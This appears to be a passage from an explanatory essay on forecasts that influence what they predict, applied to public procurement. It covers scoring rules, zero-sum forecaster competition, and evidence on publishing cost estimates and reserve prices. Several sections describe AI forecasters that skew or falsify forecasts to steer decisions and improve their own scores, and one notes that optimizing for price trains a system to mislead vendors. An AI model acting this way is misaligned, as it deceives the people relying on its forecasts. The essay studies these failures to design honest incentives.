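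A forecaster who randomizes can handle the vendor with the 80% threshold in a similar way. Over many such contracts, the city could publish 80% for five in every nine and 80.1% for the other four. The first group would renew 90% of the time and the second 67.5%, which averages to exactly 80%. Anyone who rounds to whole percentages would find the forecasts accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find randomized forecasts of this kind, however abruptly people react. The forecaster runs a learning algorithm over many rounds, keeps every version of the forecasting model, and picks one at random for each new forecast. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

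The same paper shows that forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be of little use. In its example, an event's true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Randomizing between 50% and slightly above 50% passes the accuracy tests, but the event then happens about half the time, so the forecast is no better than a coin toss. Its average squared error is about 0.25, which is as bad as any forecast can do in this example. Always publishing 0% would be slightly wrong but far more useful, because the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01.

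### Retraining until the forecast settles

Machine learning researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), whose paper gave the field its name, use the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues asked where retraining leads when the model itself keeps changing the data.

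In the contract example, repeatedly updating the forecast leads to the self-consistent one. Suppose the city signs many similar contracts, publishes a forecast for each batch, and uses the observed renewal rate as the next forecast. The first five forecasts would be 90%, 67.5%, 73.1%, 71.7% and 72.1%, each with a quarter of the previous error. At 72% the model is *performatively stable*, meaning no other model would do better on the data that results from publishing this one.

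Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if people's reactions are weak enough relative to the shape of the function that penalizes errors. For a single forecast with squared error, the condition is that moving the forecast by one point moves the outcome by less than one point. A vendor who charged 100 + 250f, where f is the forecast, would violate this condition. The self-consistent forecast would be 40%, at a price of 200, but retraining would never reach it. A forecast of 90% would raise the price so high that nobody renewed, so the next forecast would be 0%. The price would then return to 100, and the forecast to 90%.

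Retraining also needs many similar decisions. A city that replaces its bus fleet once every twelve years gives the forecaster one observation in that time, and by the next purchase its suppliers will have changed how they read forecasts. For decisions like these, the forecaster has to estimate in advance how people will react to the forecast.

A stable model can also lead to a bad outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it, even if a different model would have led to a better outcome. They distinguish *learning*, which means predicting people as they are, from *steering*, which means using predictions to move people to where the organization wants them. Steering is sometimes the purpose of a forecast, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a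 medical forecast meant to prevent the illness it predicts. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that the function used to train a model can reward good outcomes as well as accuracy.

Steering is much harder when the reader is an adversary. The best forecast for the city in the contract example is 0%, because it keeps the price at 100. But at that price the city would renew 90% of the time, and after a few contracts the vendor would stop believing the forecasts. Training a system to publish whatever forecast gets the best price amounts to training it to mislead vendors.

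### Forecasters that make themselves right

Forecasters are usually scored with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives honest forecasts the best expected score. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Honesty is guaranteed to score best only if the forecast has no effect on the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when a forecast can affect the event, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, meaning that it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made.

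In the contract example, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 68.3%. The vendor then charges about 134 and the city renews 72.9% of the time, so the forecast is nearly five percentage points too low. Forecasting too low improves the score because a lower forecast leads to a lower price, which makes renewal more certain and therefore easier to predict. The score improves only slightly, from 0.2016 to 0.1996, but a system that optimizes its score hard enough will still give the low forecast. Errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues.

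The problem is worse when forecasts are self-fulfilling, since several different forecasts can then each prove correct. A forecast that the incumbent will win can scare off rival bidders and so help it win, while a forecast of an open contest can draw them in and make it open. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run, where a high forecast frightens depositors into withdrawing. Under their formula linking the forecast to the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. But a forecaster scored only on accuracy, using the Brier score, would do best by announcing that a run is certain, which would itself raise the chance of a run to 94.6%.

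An AI system trained only on past records gets no direct reward for steering decisions toward its own forecasts, because those forecasts came too late to affect anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways this behavior could still arise. A system might choose its forecasts by searching for the highest expected score, or carry habits from historical data into settings where it does have influence. Selection could also produce the behavior without any intent. If an organization tries several forecasting systems on live decisions and keeps the one that scores best, it will favor any system whose forecasts happen to make the predicted decisions more likely.

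Reading an AI system's forecast can make people more likely to do what it predicts. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants faced the same choice in five rounds and learned after each one what an AI system had predicted. The system's method of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants moved toward its predictions. They were individuals in an artificial task, whereas a procurement committee is constrained by budgets and rules. But staff who read a 90% forecast of their own decision can also be influenced by it, so an internal forecast can shift the outcome even if no vendor sees it.

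### Two forecasters in competition

A forecaster can keep a forecast from influencing events by making it conditional on what people do. A city choosing between two vendors could ask for the chance of on-time delivery with each. But this gives the forecaster another way to manipulate the decision, which Hudson illustrates with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. In the city's case, suppose the true chances are 50% for vendor 1 and 25% for vendor 2, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If the forecaster is honest, the city picks vendor 1 and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that vendor 1 has only a 20% chance, the city picks vendor 2, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The lie goes undetected because the city never finds out how vendor 1 would have done.

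Hudson proposes using two forecasters and giving each one its own accuracy score minus the other's. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the city toward an easy prediction, because that raises both scores equally. The city judges each vendor by the more favorable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster claims 20% for vendor 1 and the other honestly reports 50%, the city picks vendor 1 and the honest forecaster comes out about 0.22 ahead on average. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true odds, and that both forecasters are honest about that action. The proof relies on the fact that competitors whose scores sum to zero must each expect zero in equilibrium, which rules out any lie that the other could profitably expose. Hudson also shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum type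 works, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions, for a simulated decision maker. The training deliberately let the networks score better by influencing the decision. Networks trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the action the decision maker chose but less accurate across all eight, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the results kept improving. When Hudson applied zero-sum scoring to networks that had already learned to manipulate, the version with two slightly different forecasts removed the manipulation faster than taking away the reward for it did.

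The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true odds. If one knows nothing and always gives every outcome the same probability, its score is constant, and subtracting that score leaves the other forecaster with the same incentive to manipulate as if it were scored alone. Two copies of one AI system would come closer to meeting the assumption than two rival products would. Hudson's experiments also used a toy environment rather than real decisions. A more basic limit for a city worried about its vendor is that joint scoring removes only the forecaster's reason to steer the decision, so the vendor still has a reason to raise the price.

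### Private or public?

The correct forecast for the same renewal is 90% if the vendor never sees it and 72% if the vendor reads and believes it, so an organization has to state which it means. If a city calculates 90% for internal use and then posts it, only 67.5% of such contracts will renew, and its model will look bad. Staff who plan around 72% while the city publishes nothing will set aside too little money for renewals. If a private forecast leaks, the city has to recalculate it, even though nothing about the city has changed.

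The city could avoid choosing by forecasting the chance of renewal at each price, such as 90% at 100, 80% at 120 and 70% at 140. Those figures stay correct no matter who reads them. But they also let the vendor find its most profitable price, 140. At that price the city's expected gain is $49,000, less than with the self-consistent forecast.

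## What happened when public buyers published their cost estimates and purchase plans?

Highway departments have faced a version of the city's problem for decades. Before a US state asks for bids on a bridge or a stretch of road, its staff estimate the cost. This engineer's estimate is also a clue to which bids the state will accept, because the state compares the bids with it. Oklahoma's transportation department, for example, could reject the lowest bid and hold a new auction if that bid was more than 7% above the estimate.

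States differ in whether they show bidders the cost estimate. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2008), in *The impact of public information on bidding in highway procurement auctions*, counted eight states that released the exact estimate before bidding, 14 that released a range and five that gave a budget figure, which could include other costs. The other 23 released nothing before the bids were opened, and eight of those never released the estimate.

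### Why releasing the estimate can lower bids

Suppose five contractors want to build a bridge that will cost $1 million, whoever does the work. None of them knows the cost, so each makes an estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 too low to $200,000 too high. On average, the lowest of the five estimates is $133,000 below the true cost, so if every contractor simply bid its estimate, the winner would usually lose money. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and it is why bidders for the city's old bus depot would hold back. In a standard model where the contractors know nothing else about the cost, each contractor's best bid is its estimate plus $200,000, which leaves the winner an average profit of about $67,000.

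If publishing the state's soil tests and estimate cuts each contractor's error to at most $50,000, the best margin also falls to $50,000 and the winner's average profit to about $17,000. The state then pays $50,000 less on average, and the bids are closer together.

Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved a general version of this for first-price auctions in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (1982). In these auctions, each bidder submits one sealed bid and the winner trades at the price it named. A seller's policy of always publishing what it knows about the item's value cannot lower the expected price and may raise it. For a buyer of construction work, the same policy cannot raise the expected cost and may lower it. The reasoning, known as the *linkage principle*, is that a bidder earns less from evidence only it has when every bid follows shared evidence more closely.

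De Silva and colleagues model a contractor's cost as having a private part, such as the age of its machines, and a part common to all bidders, such as soil conditions. The common part is the average of everyone's estimates. With three bidders, each contractor's estimate makes up a third of that average. If the state adds its own estimate, each contractor's share drops to a quarter, so its private knowledge gives it less of an advantage. When costs are entirely private, the state's estimate has no effect on the bids.

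The benefit of publishing the estimate depends on bidders competing and allowing for the winner's curse. Suppose the five contractors had been adding only $100,000 to their estimates. The average winning bid would have been $967,000, less than the bridge costs to build. If the published estimate cut their errors to $50,000 and they then chose the right margin, the state would pay $1,017,000, which is $50,000 more than if it had published nothing. De Silva and colleagues cite laboratory auctions in which Milgrom and Weber's prediction failed because bidders strayed from the theoretical strategy.

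### Oklahoma opens its estimates

Until November 1999, it was a felony for an Oklahoma official to disclose a cost estimate before the auction. The legislature then opened the estimates to public inspection, and a second change in April 2000 gave bidders access to the full details. Texas had published its estimates all along. De Silva and colleagues compared Oklahoma with the Texas districts along its border, which have similar soil and use similar materials, from January 1998 to August 2003, with a main sample of 13,282 bids. They divided each bid by the engineer's estimate to compare large and small projects, and adjusted for the number of bidders, each firm's workload and distance from the site, and local business conditions.

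The average bid in Oklahoma was 11.7% above the estimate before the change and 2.7% above it afterward. Bids also fell in Texas, from 10.5% to 5.1% above the estimate, so the new law cannot explain the whole drop in Oklahoma. The table shows how much more the Oklahoma figures changed than the Texas ones, after the adjustments, in percentage points of the engineer's estimate.

| | All projects | Asphalt paving | Bridges |
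|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | −5.0 | +1.2 | −9.6 |
| Winning bid | −1.4 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Spread of bids within an auction (standard deviation) | −4.4 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

De Silva and colleagues expected the difference between bridge and asphalt contracts. A paving contract specifies the area, depth and material, so bids differ mainly because contractors' own costs differ. With a bridge, nobody may know the soil conditions until digging starts, or how much repair is needed until some of the demolition is done. All bidders share that uncertainty, and a public estimate can reduce it.

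The comparison also helps to rule out other explanations. A budget squeeze in Oklahoma, or a change in how its engineers calculated their estimates, would probably have affected paving as well as bridges. When the law changed, bids did not fall on projects that Oklahoma had failed to award the first time. Bidders on those projects already had a good idea of the estimate, because the state released it after the first round. Oklahoma's bids had also not been drifting down relative to the estimate before the change.

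The state's savings are much less certain. The fall in winning bids across all projects is too small to distinguish from chance, and the fall for bridges is significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. The researchers suggest that a bidder that is very optimistic about the cost may raise its bid after seeing the state's figure, as the careless contractors in the bridge example would. Oklahoma also attracted about 0.44 fewer bidders per auction than expected from the Texas trend, perhaps because tighter competition left less profit to bid for. Average bids were still 4.3 points lower after accounting for the smaller number of bidders. The results suggest that publishing the estimate did not cost Oklahoma money and may have saved it a good deal on bridges.

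### Michigan announces next month's contracts

Michigan also published its engineer's estimates, and it advertised highway contracts up to six weeks before auction. Because it held auctions once a month, a contractor bidding in May could already see some of June's contracts. These notices were close to a forecast of the state's purchases. Raisingh (2020), in *The Effect of Pre-announcements on Participation and Bidding in Dynamic Auctions*, studied 3,746 Michigan auctions for asphalt work between 2002 and 2010.

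Hot asphalt cools on the road, so a contractor can usually do a nearby job for less than a distant one. Contractors also have a limited number of crews. Suppose a contractor could do a job today for $900,000, and has a 40% chance of winning a job near its yard next month that would earn it $50,000 in profit. If it can't do both, winning today's job costs it an expected $20,000 in lost profit, so it should treat today's job as costing $920,000. It will bid higher or not bid. A contractor that doesn't know about next month's job has less reason to do either.

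Contractors in Michigan behaved this way. When the state had announced a contract worth more than $750,000 within 25 kilometers of a contractor's yard, that yard bid two to three percentage points higher, relative to the engineer's estimate, in the current auctions. Raisingh then built a model of the market to estimate how yards would respond if the state announced both small and large contracts nearby. In the model, yards that bought their asphalt became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to sit out the current month, and yards that made their own became 13 to 15 points more likely. When the state announced no nearby contracts, yards that bought their asphalt became 1 to 2 points more likely to bid. Announcements changed the bids of yards that did take part by only about $500 to $3,100.

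Raisingh used the model to simulate the same auctions without advance announcements. In the simulation, the average number of bidders rose by 5.7%, and the state spent $14.7 million (0.6%) less over the nine years. Construction costs fell by $33.5 million because an extra bidder sometimes had the lowest costs. But contractors spent $41.6 million more on taking part in auctions, so their total costs rose by $8.1 million. The lowest-cost bidder also lost slightly more often, in 7.4% of auctions instead of 6.4%.

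By these figures, the contractors gained $22.8 million from the announcements. Of this, $14.7 million was leverage, since it came from the state, and $8.1 million came from lower costs. Raisingh concludes that Michigan should stop announcing contracts early, even when judged on the broader measure of the state's spending plus the contractors' costs. That measure counts the state's payments as a loss but not as income to the contractors. If the two sides matter equally, the payments cancel out and the announcements produced a net gain of $8.1 million.

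Both figures depend heavily on the model. It estimates that taking part in an auction costs 8% to 12% of the engineer's estimate, or at least $55,000 on a $500,000 project, whereas civil engineers told Raisingh that preparing a bid costs $5,000 to $10,000. Raisingh says part of the gap arises because the model's figure includes what a contractor gains by not bidding. If the true cost is nearer the civil engineers' figure, extra bidders waste less and the case for ending the announcements is stronger. However, the simulated auctions average 2.6 bidders, compared with 5.2 in the real ones, partly because the model lets each yard bid on only one contract a month. One more bidder usually matters less in a crowded auction, so the model may overstate the saving to the state.

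### Why one release cost the buyer and the other did not

In Oklahoma, the published estimates gave bidders a better idea of what the job would cost, which all of them wanted to know. Each could then bid closer to that cost without fear of a loss. In Michigan, contractors learned from the notices what other jobs they could bid on, which gave each a reason to prefer some jobs to others. Contractors who can choose among jobs don't have to compete as hard for any one of them.

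The Oklahoma evidence is stronger because it comes from an actual change in the law, while Michigan's $14.7 million comes from a simulation. Both studies found that information can reduce the number of bidders, but in Oklahoma the remaining bidders competed harder.

A city's AI forecast could resemble a published cost estimate or a published purchase plan. If the system predicts how many hours a software migration will take, vendors who see the figure face less risk and may reduce their safety margin. If it predicts that the city will replace its payroll system next spring, a vendor with a small team may skip a smaller contract this autumn to wait for it. A forecast of which vendor will win is less like either, because it concerns rivals' chance of winning the current contract.

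### When suppliers coordinate

The argument for releasing estimates assumes that bidders compete. In 1983 the US Departments of Transportation and Justice advised states to keep their estimates secret until they awarded the contract, because releasing them might "encourage and facilitate bid rigging". De Silva and colleagues knew of no prosecution for bid rigging in Oklahoma's highway auctions during the years they studied, and they found no sign that bids gradually rose again after the law changed.

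Companies that want to fix prices have to agree on a price, and a published estimate gives them a natural target. They also have to divide up the contracts, which is easier if they know what the buyer will purchase next, and make sure nobody cheats by secretly offering a discount. An experiment in openness in Denmark seems to have given sellers a way to prevent such cheating.

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete had high list prices and gave individual customers confidential discounts, often of 25% or more. In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 production sites and publish them by company, hoping that builders would shop around and push prices down. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices for the two grades of concrete covered rose by 15 to 20% within a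 year. By the Council's figures, they rose by 19% from January to October 1994, while consumer prices rose by 1.9% over roughly the same period.

The timing and location of the increase both suggest that publishing the prices caused it. The Council released the January figures in April and the April figures in early July. Between April and July, prices at the four main plants in Aarhus jumped by 20 to 25%. Price differences among those plants shrank from as much as 30% around the average to between 2% and 4%, and the largest discounts disappeared. Prices rose far less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half the sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

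Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the jump. Concrete production did rise by almost 20% in 1994, but it remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50% higher than in 1994, plants had used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages barely changed and cement became cheaper. But the researchers had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions the Council did not cover, so they could not make the kind of comparison possible between Oklahoma and Texas. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996. It acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had gone up.

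The Danish figures were records of what sellers had charged, not a buyer's forecast, so they are only indirect evidence about advisory AI output. A forecast that the city will probably renew a contract would not help one vendor catch another giving discounts. A system that published the price it expected from each named vendor, and updated the figures after every deal, would come much closer to doing so. Official publication may also matter, because a cartel can put more trust in figures from a government body. The Danish trade association did not collect sales prices from its members, and Albaek and colleagues think that members who gave secret discounts would also have had reason to misreport them.

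### Japan's ceiling prices

According to Yamaki and Yabuki (2021), Japanese contracting offices must set a ceiling price for public works and disqualify anyone who bids above it. They also use the ceiling to calculate a minimum price, and a bid below that triggers an investigation. National guidance is to keep the ceiling secret until after the bidding, but local governments may legally announce it earlier.

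In *予定価格の公表について* ("On the Publication of Ceiling Prices"), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications gives the reasons for keeping ceiling prices secret. Bidders may treat a published ceiling as a benchmark, which keeps winning bids high and makes bid rigging easier. They may also put less effort into their own estimates, so a company that can't estimate a job's cost properly could win it by working from the published figure. And because the minimum price depends on the ceiling, bidders can often guess one from the other.

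The last of these problems occurred in Nara Prefecture. After a leak in fiscal 2007, the prefecture began publishing both the ceiling and the minimum price for all its projects before bidding. Its *入札契約制度改革について* ("On Reform of the Bidding and Contract System") reports that bids drifted toward the minimum and that the prefecture had to settle many auctions by drawing lots among identical bids. The ministry's worry about high prices may still hold where companies collude, since they can aim for the ceiling, while competing companies bid down toward the minimum. Nara got low prices but could no longer tell a skilled contractor from one that had copied the published minimum.

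Keeping the ceiling secret gives bidders a reason to obtain it illicitly. The ministry lists ending attempts to extract the figure from officials as one advantage of early publication. Tanaka describes how officials in Japan have sometimes leaked the confidential ceiling to a company they wanted to win, a practice common enough to have a name, *kansei-dango*, or bid rigging with official help. A leak to one bidder is worse for competition than publication to all of them, because the others can't adjust.

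Officials can also help a cartel without revealing any price. Japan's note for the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) describes bid rigging on farm engineering works in Hokkaido, where the government office buying the work had indicated which companies it preferred to win. The case led to a law against officials' involvement in bid rigging. An AI system that published the likely winner of each coming contract could accidentally give companies similar guidance. They would still have to agree to follow it, but they would no longer need to negotiate whose turn it was or find a cooperative official.

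### Rules that pull both ways

US federal rules have long favored keeping cost estimates secret. Section 36.203 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, limits access to the construction estimate to officials whose duties require it. Under section 36.204, agencies instead give bidders a price range, such as $1 million to $5 million, which lets a contractor judge whether a project is the right size without giving it a precise target. The Oklahoma evidence suggests that federal agencies may be giving up some savings on complicated projects by withholding their estimates, at least where enough companies compete.

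Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, a public body that expects to spend more than £100 million on relevant contracts in the coming financial year must publish a pipeline notice. The notice lists contracts worth more than £2 million that the body expects to advertise over the next 18 months. Michigan's experience suggests that suppliers will use such lists to choose which jobs to bid on, and that buyers may pay slightly more as a result. But Michigan's contractors had only a few weeks' notice of the next auction. With 18 months' notice, a supplier can hire staff or enter a new line of work, which could bring in bidders that Raisingh's model leaves out because it assumes a fixed set of contractors.

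AI could make both kinds of forecast much cheaper to produce, but an AI cost estimate may contain different information from an engineer's. Engineers consult past bids, but they can also draw on soil tests, site visits and lists of materials, some of which bidders have not seen. A system trained mainly on past contracts would learn what the winners charged. Bidders know much of that already, so publishing its estimate would do less to reduce their shared uncertainty about a new bridge.

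Past prices can also include overcharges. Suppose a cartel has been charging $1.15 million for jobs that would cost $1 million in a competitive market, so the AI system estimates the next one at $1.15 million. If the buyer publishes that estimate and accepts bids up to 7% above it, the cartel can bid about $1.23 million. Once the buyer retrains the system on the new price, the cartel can raise its next bid by another 7%. Keeping the estimate secret would make the limit harder to find, but the buyer would still be training the system on inflated prices.

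A buyer could avoid much of this by publishing evidence about the job, such as soil tests, measurements and quantities of material, while keeping its predicted price secret. The evidence reduces the uncertainty that makes honest contractors bid high, and it helps a cartel work out how much the buyer will accept less than the price would.

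## What do auctions show about revealing the price an organization will accept?

Some auctioneers announce the reserve price, the lowest the seller will accept, and others keep it secret, so researchers can compare what happens in each case. An announced reserve is also a promise not to accept less. An AI forecast that a city will probably turn down anything under $4 million for its old bus depot gives bidders a similar number without the promise, so the evidence from auctions only partly applies to it.

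### Reasons to announce and reasons to hide

Suppose a city has one bidder for a used fire engine. The most the bidder will pay is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100,000, and keeping the engine is worth $20,000 to the city. If the city announces a reserve of $60,000, the bidder pays it 40% of the time, so the city expects $36,000, counting the engine's value when it doesn't sell. If the city announces nothing and decides after seeing the bid, it should accept anything above $20,000. A bidder who works this out will offer barely more than that, and the city ends up with about $20,000.

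The $60,000 comes from a 1981 result in auction theory, which gives the best reserve as r = v + (1 − F(r))/f(r). Here v is the seller's own value, F(r) is the chance that a bidder's limit is below r, and f(r) is how densely limits cluster around r. For the fire engine, r = 20,000 + (100,000 − r), so r = 60,000. The best reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, as Foster and Ødegaard (2026) point out in *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models*. In *First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions with Secret Reservation Prices*, Elyakime, Laffont and colleagues (1994) show that a seller with a secret reserve does best to set it at the item's value to the seller, and that a public reserve is better for the seller.

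Many sellers keep their reserves secret. One reason is that this lets them attract more bidders with a low opening price. In *What is the cost of low participation in French Timber auctions?*, Préget and Waelbroeck found that, compared with auctions with two bidders, the highest bid was 22% lower with one bidder and 37% higher with three or more. Secrecy can also hide the seller's doubts about the item. Pasha Andreyanov's *Secret reserve prices* quotes Orley Ashenfelter's observation that art auctioneers treat every item as if it had sold and reveal only afterward which ones did not.

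A secret reserve price makes collusion harder, as Japan's secret ceiling prices do, because a cartel of buyers that has to guess the reserve may bid too little and win nothing. It can also raise the bids of cautious companies that are competing honestly, because they could lose by bidding below the reserve as well as by being outbid.

However, a seller that rejects every bid often negotiates or tries again later, so bidders who don't know the reserve may start low and hope for a second round. Some sellers also use failed auctions to learn what bidders would pay. It is unclear why sensible bidders would reveal that to a seller who doesn't intend to sell. *Secret reserve prices by uninformed sellers* (Andreyanov and Caoui, 2022) raises this problem with an earlier explanation of secret reserves on eBay.

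### An experiment with Pokémon cards

For *Public versus Secret Reserve Prices in eBay Auctions*, Katkar and Reiley (2007) auctioned 50 matched pairs of Pokémon cards. They gave one card in each pair a low minimum bid and a higher secret reserve. They made the other card's reserve public by using it as the minimum bid. The cards with secret reserves were less likely to sell, attracted fewer serious bidders and brought a lower expected price.

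Katkar and Reiley chose the reserves themselves, so the results don't depend on which sellers prefer secrecy. But the cards were cheap, and a bidder who learned that a bid was below the reserve could easily look for another seller. A company bidding for a bus depot has fewer alternatives and more reason to keep trying.

*The effect of different reserve prices on auction outcomes* describes another eBay experiment, which used $20 Starbucks gift cards. Any price floor reduced the number of bidders, and public floors reduced it most. This is compatible with Katkar and Reiley's result. A public minimum of $15 keeps out everyone who would have bid $5, but they were not going to win. The number of bidders willing to pay more than the reserve matters much more to the seller than the total number.

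### French timber

The French public forest service, the Office National des Forêts (ONF), sells standing trees by sealed bid, and the highest bidder pays its own bid. The ONF sets a secret reserve for each tract but may accept less after it opens the bids. If a tract doesn't sell, the ONF reveals the reserve. In *Secret reserve prices*, Andreyanov says early studies treated these reserves as random. In *Timber Sale Auctions with Random Reserve Prices* (2003), Li and Perrigne estimated that an optimal announced reserve would significantly raise the ONF's profits, although it would sell less timber.

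Andreyanov and Caoui asked ONF officers why they kept the reserves secret. The officers said they don't know exactly what the timber is worth and that bidders know more. The ONF surveys about 200 tracts per sale and publishes rough estimates, while sawmills send their own people to inspect the trees. One buyer complained that the ONF had announced 798 cubic meters of oak in a forest where his company found 500.

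Bids can therefore correct the seller's estimate. Suppose a tract is worth either €5,000 or €15,000 to the ONF, which can't tell which, and each mill's value is within €5,000 of the true one. An announced reserve of €15,000 would prevent a sale if the tract is worth €5,000, and a reserve of €5,000 could let a €15,000 tract go to a mill that values it at less than the ONF does. If the ONF waits for the bids before setting its reserve, a bid above €10,000 shows that the tract is worth €15,000. This works only if the mills bid independently, because a cartel could make a good tract look poor by keeping every bid low.

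The data cover 2,262 tracts that the ONF auctioned in eastern France in the fall of 2003. The ONF sold about half of the tracts whose highest bid was below the reserve. It sold 32% of such tracts when there was one bid and 70% when there were six or more, which is consistent with it learning from the bids. Andreyanov and Caoui estimated a model, mainly from 283 tracts with three bidders each, and simulated other policies. In the table, total value combines the gains of the ONF and the winning bidder.

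| Policy | Revenue per auction | Total value per auction | Tracts sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret reserve, open to revision | €13,216 | €17,380 | 77% |
| Announced reserve | €13,991 | €16,984 | 61% |
| No reserve | €12,919 | €17,850 | 100% |
| Announced reserve, with the ONF fully informed | €13,961 | €18,164 | 85% |

An announced reserve raises revenue by 5.9% but lowers total value by 2.3%. The ONF may reasonably prefer the secret reserve, because its job includes supplying local mills at prices that keep them competitive. But the simulations only weakly support its current practice, since selling every tract without a reserve would create more total value. A better rule for learning from the bids would put 87% of the weight on the average bid and 13% on the ONF's own appraisal.

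### Why the results differ

Sellers earned more with an announced reserve in both the eBay experiment and the timber studies. Keeping the reserve secret made a sale less likely on eBay but more likely in the French simulations. Katkar and Reiley's secret reserve was as firm as their public one, whereas the ONF often waived its reserve. The French simulations also hold the number of bidders fixed, so they leave out the drop in bidders that hurt Katkar and Reiley's secret auctions. Andreyanov and Caoui note that if mills knew the reserve before inspecting a tract, a low one might attract them and a high one might keep them away.

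A published AI forecast would probably not bring the ONF the extra 5.9%, because a forecast is not a commitment and mills would expect the ONF to give way, as it often does now.

### When a seller's algorithm learns from past bids

AI systems can now set reserves for items that have never sold before. Foster and Ødegaard trained a language model on the listings and bids of about 65,800 online used-car auctions with secret reserves. The model reads a new listing and estimates how much bidders will pay, and a version of the 1981 formula turns that estimate into a reserve. In the half of the data set aside for this calculation, the model's reserves would have produced a net $165.8 million more in automatic sales, a 14.6% increase over the existing policy. Some of these would not be new sales, because an unmet reserve on this site leads to private negotiation, which can also end in a sale. The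 calculation also assumes that bidders would behave as before.

That assumption is weakest when the same buyer returns many times. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) is motivated by online advertising, where one company may buy thousands of ad slots a day from the same seller and is sometimes the only bidder. In the paper's model, the seller announces its pricing algorithm in advance, and the buyer chooses the best response to it. By rejecting early prices, the buyer can lower the algorithm's estimate of what the buyer will pay.

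Suppose a seller offers an ad slot in each of 100 rounds, starting at $1 and cutting the price by 10% after every rejection. The buyer values each slot at 80 cents. An honest buyer rejects the first three prices, then buys the other 97 slots at 73 cents each, for a total of about $71. A buyer who knows the rule profits most by rejecting the first 23 prices, including 20 that would have given it a profit, and then buying the other 77 slots at 9 cents each, for a total of less than $7.

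The seller can limit this if the buyer loses value by waiting. Suppose each slot is worth 10% less to the buyer than the one before, because a product launch is further in the past. The buyer still gains by rejecting some good prices, but only until the price falls to 39 cents, and the seller earns about $35. If the seller also cuts the price by only 1% at a time, the buyer accepts 73 cents and the seller earns about $51, because each false rejection gains the buyer less.

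Amin and colleagues measure the seller's loss by *strategic regret*, the gap between its revenue and what it would earn from an honest buyer if it knew the best price from the start. They give algorithms that reduce this loss to almost nothing per round if the buyer is impatient enough. If the buyer is perfectly patient, they prove that every algorithm can lose a fixed share of revenue however long the two sides trade, because the buyer controls the data the seller learns from.

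Later researchers improved the algorithms for impatient buyers. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) describes one that deters buyers from rejecting prices below their true value. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) describes one that never lowers its price, so a buyer cannot get a discount by pretending to value the item less. With this second algorithm, the seller's total loss grows only like log log T, where T is the number of rounds. Between a thousand rounds and a million, log log T increases by about a third, while √T, the rate for some earlier algorithms, increases about thirtyfold.

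With several bidders, a seller can keep each bidder from influencing the price that bidder faces later. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, describe two common precautions: ignoring the highest bid in each auction when estimating what bidders will pay, and pooling many kinds of ads so that one advertiser has little effect. Foster and Ødegaard's method also ignores the highest bid and pools bids on thousands of different cars, although they chose this approach for statistical reasons. A person buying one car therefore has little power to distort the estimates, but a large dealer who bids every day might have more.

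A seller who understands a buyer's bidding software can also exploit it. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls a bidding algorithm *strategically robust* if such a seller cannot earn more per auction than the best one-time auction would bring. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) presents algorithms that meet this standard. A city whose purchasing system learns from past deals should ask for a similar guarantee, because a single vendor can inflate the prices the system learns from, just as a cartel can.

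### What dealers inferred from the Federal Reserve's model

Between November 2010 and September 2011, the Federal Reserve bought $780 billion of US Treasury bonds to hold down long-term interest rates, a policy called quantitative easing. It bought them at auctions from large financial firms called dealers. To compare dealers' offers on different bonds, the Fed used an internal model that estimated what each bond should be worth, based on the market prices of Treasury bonds generally.

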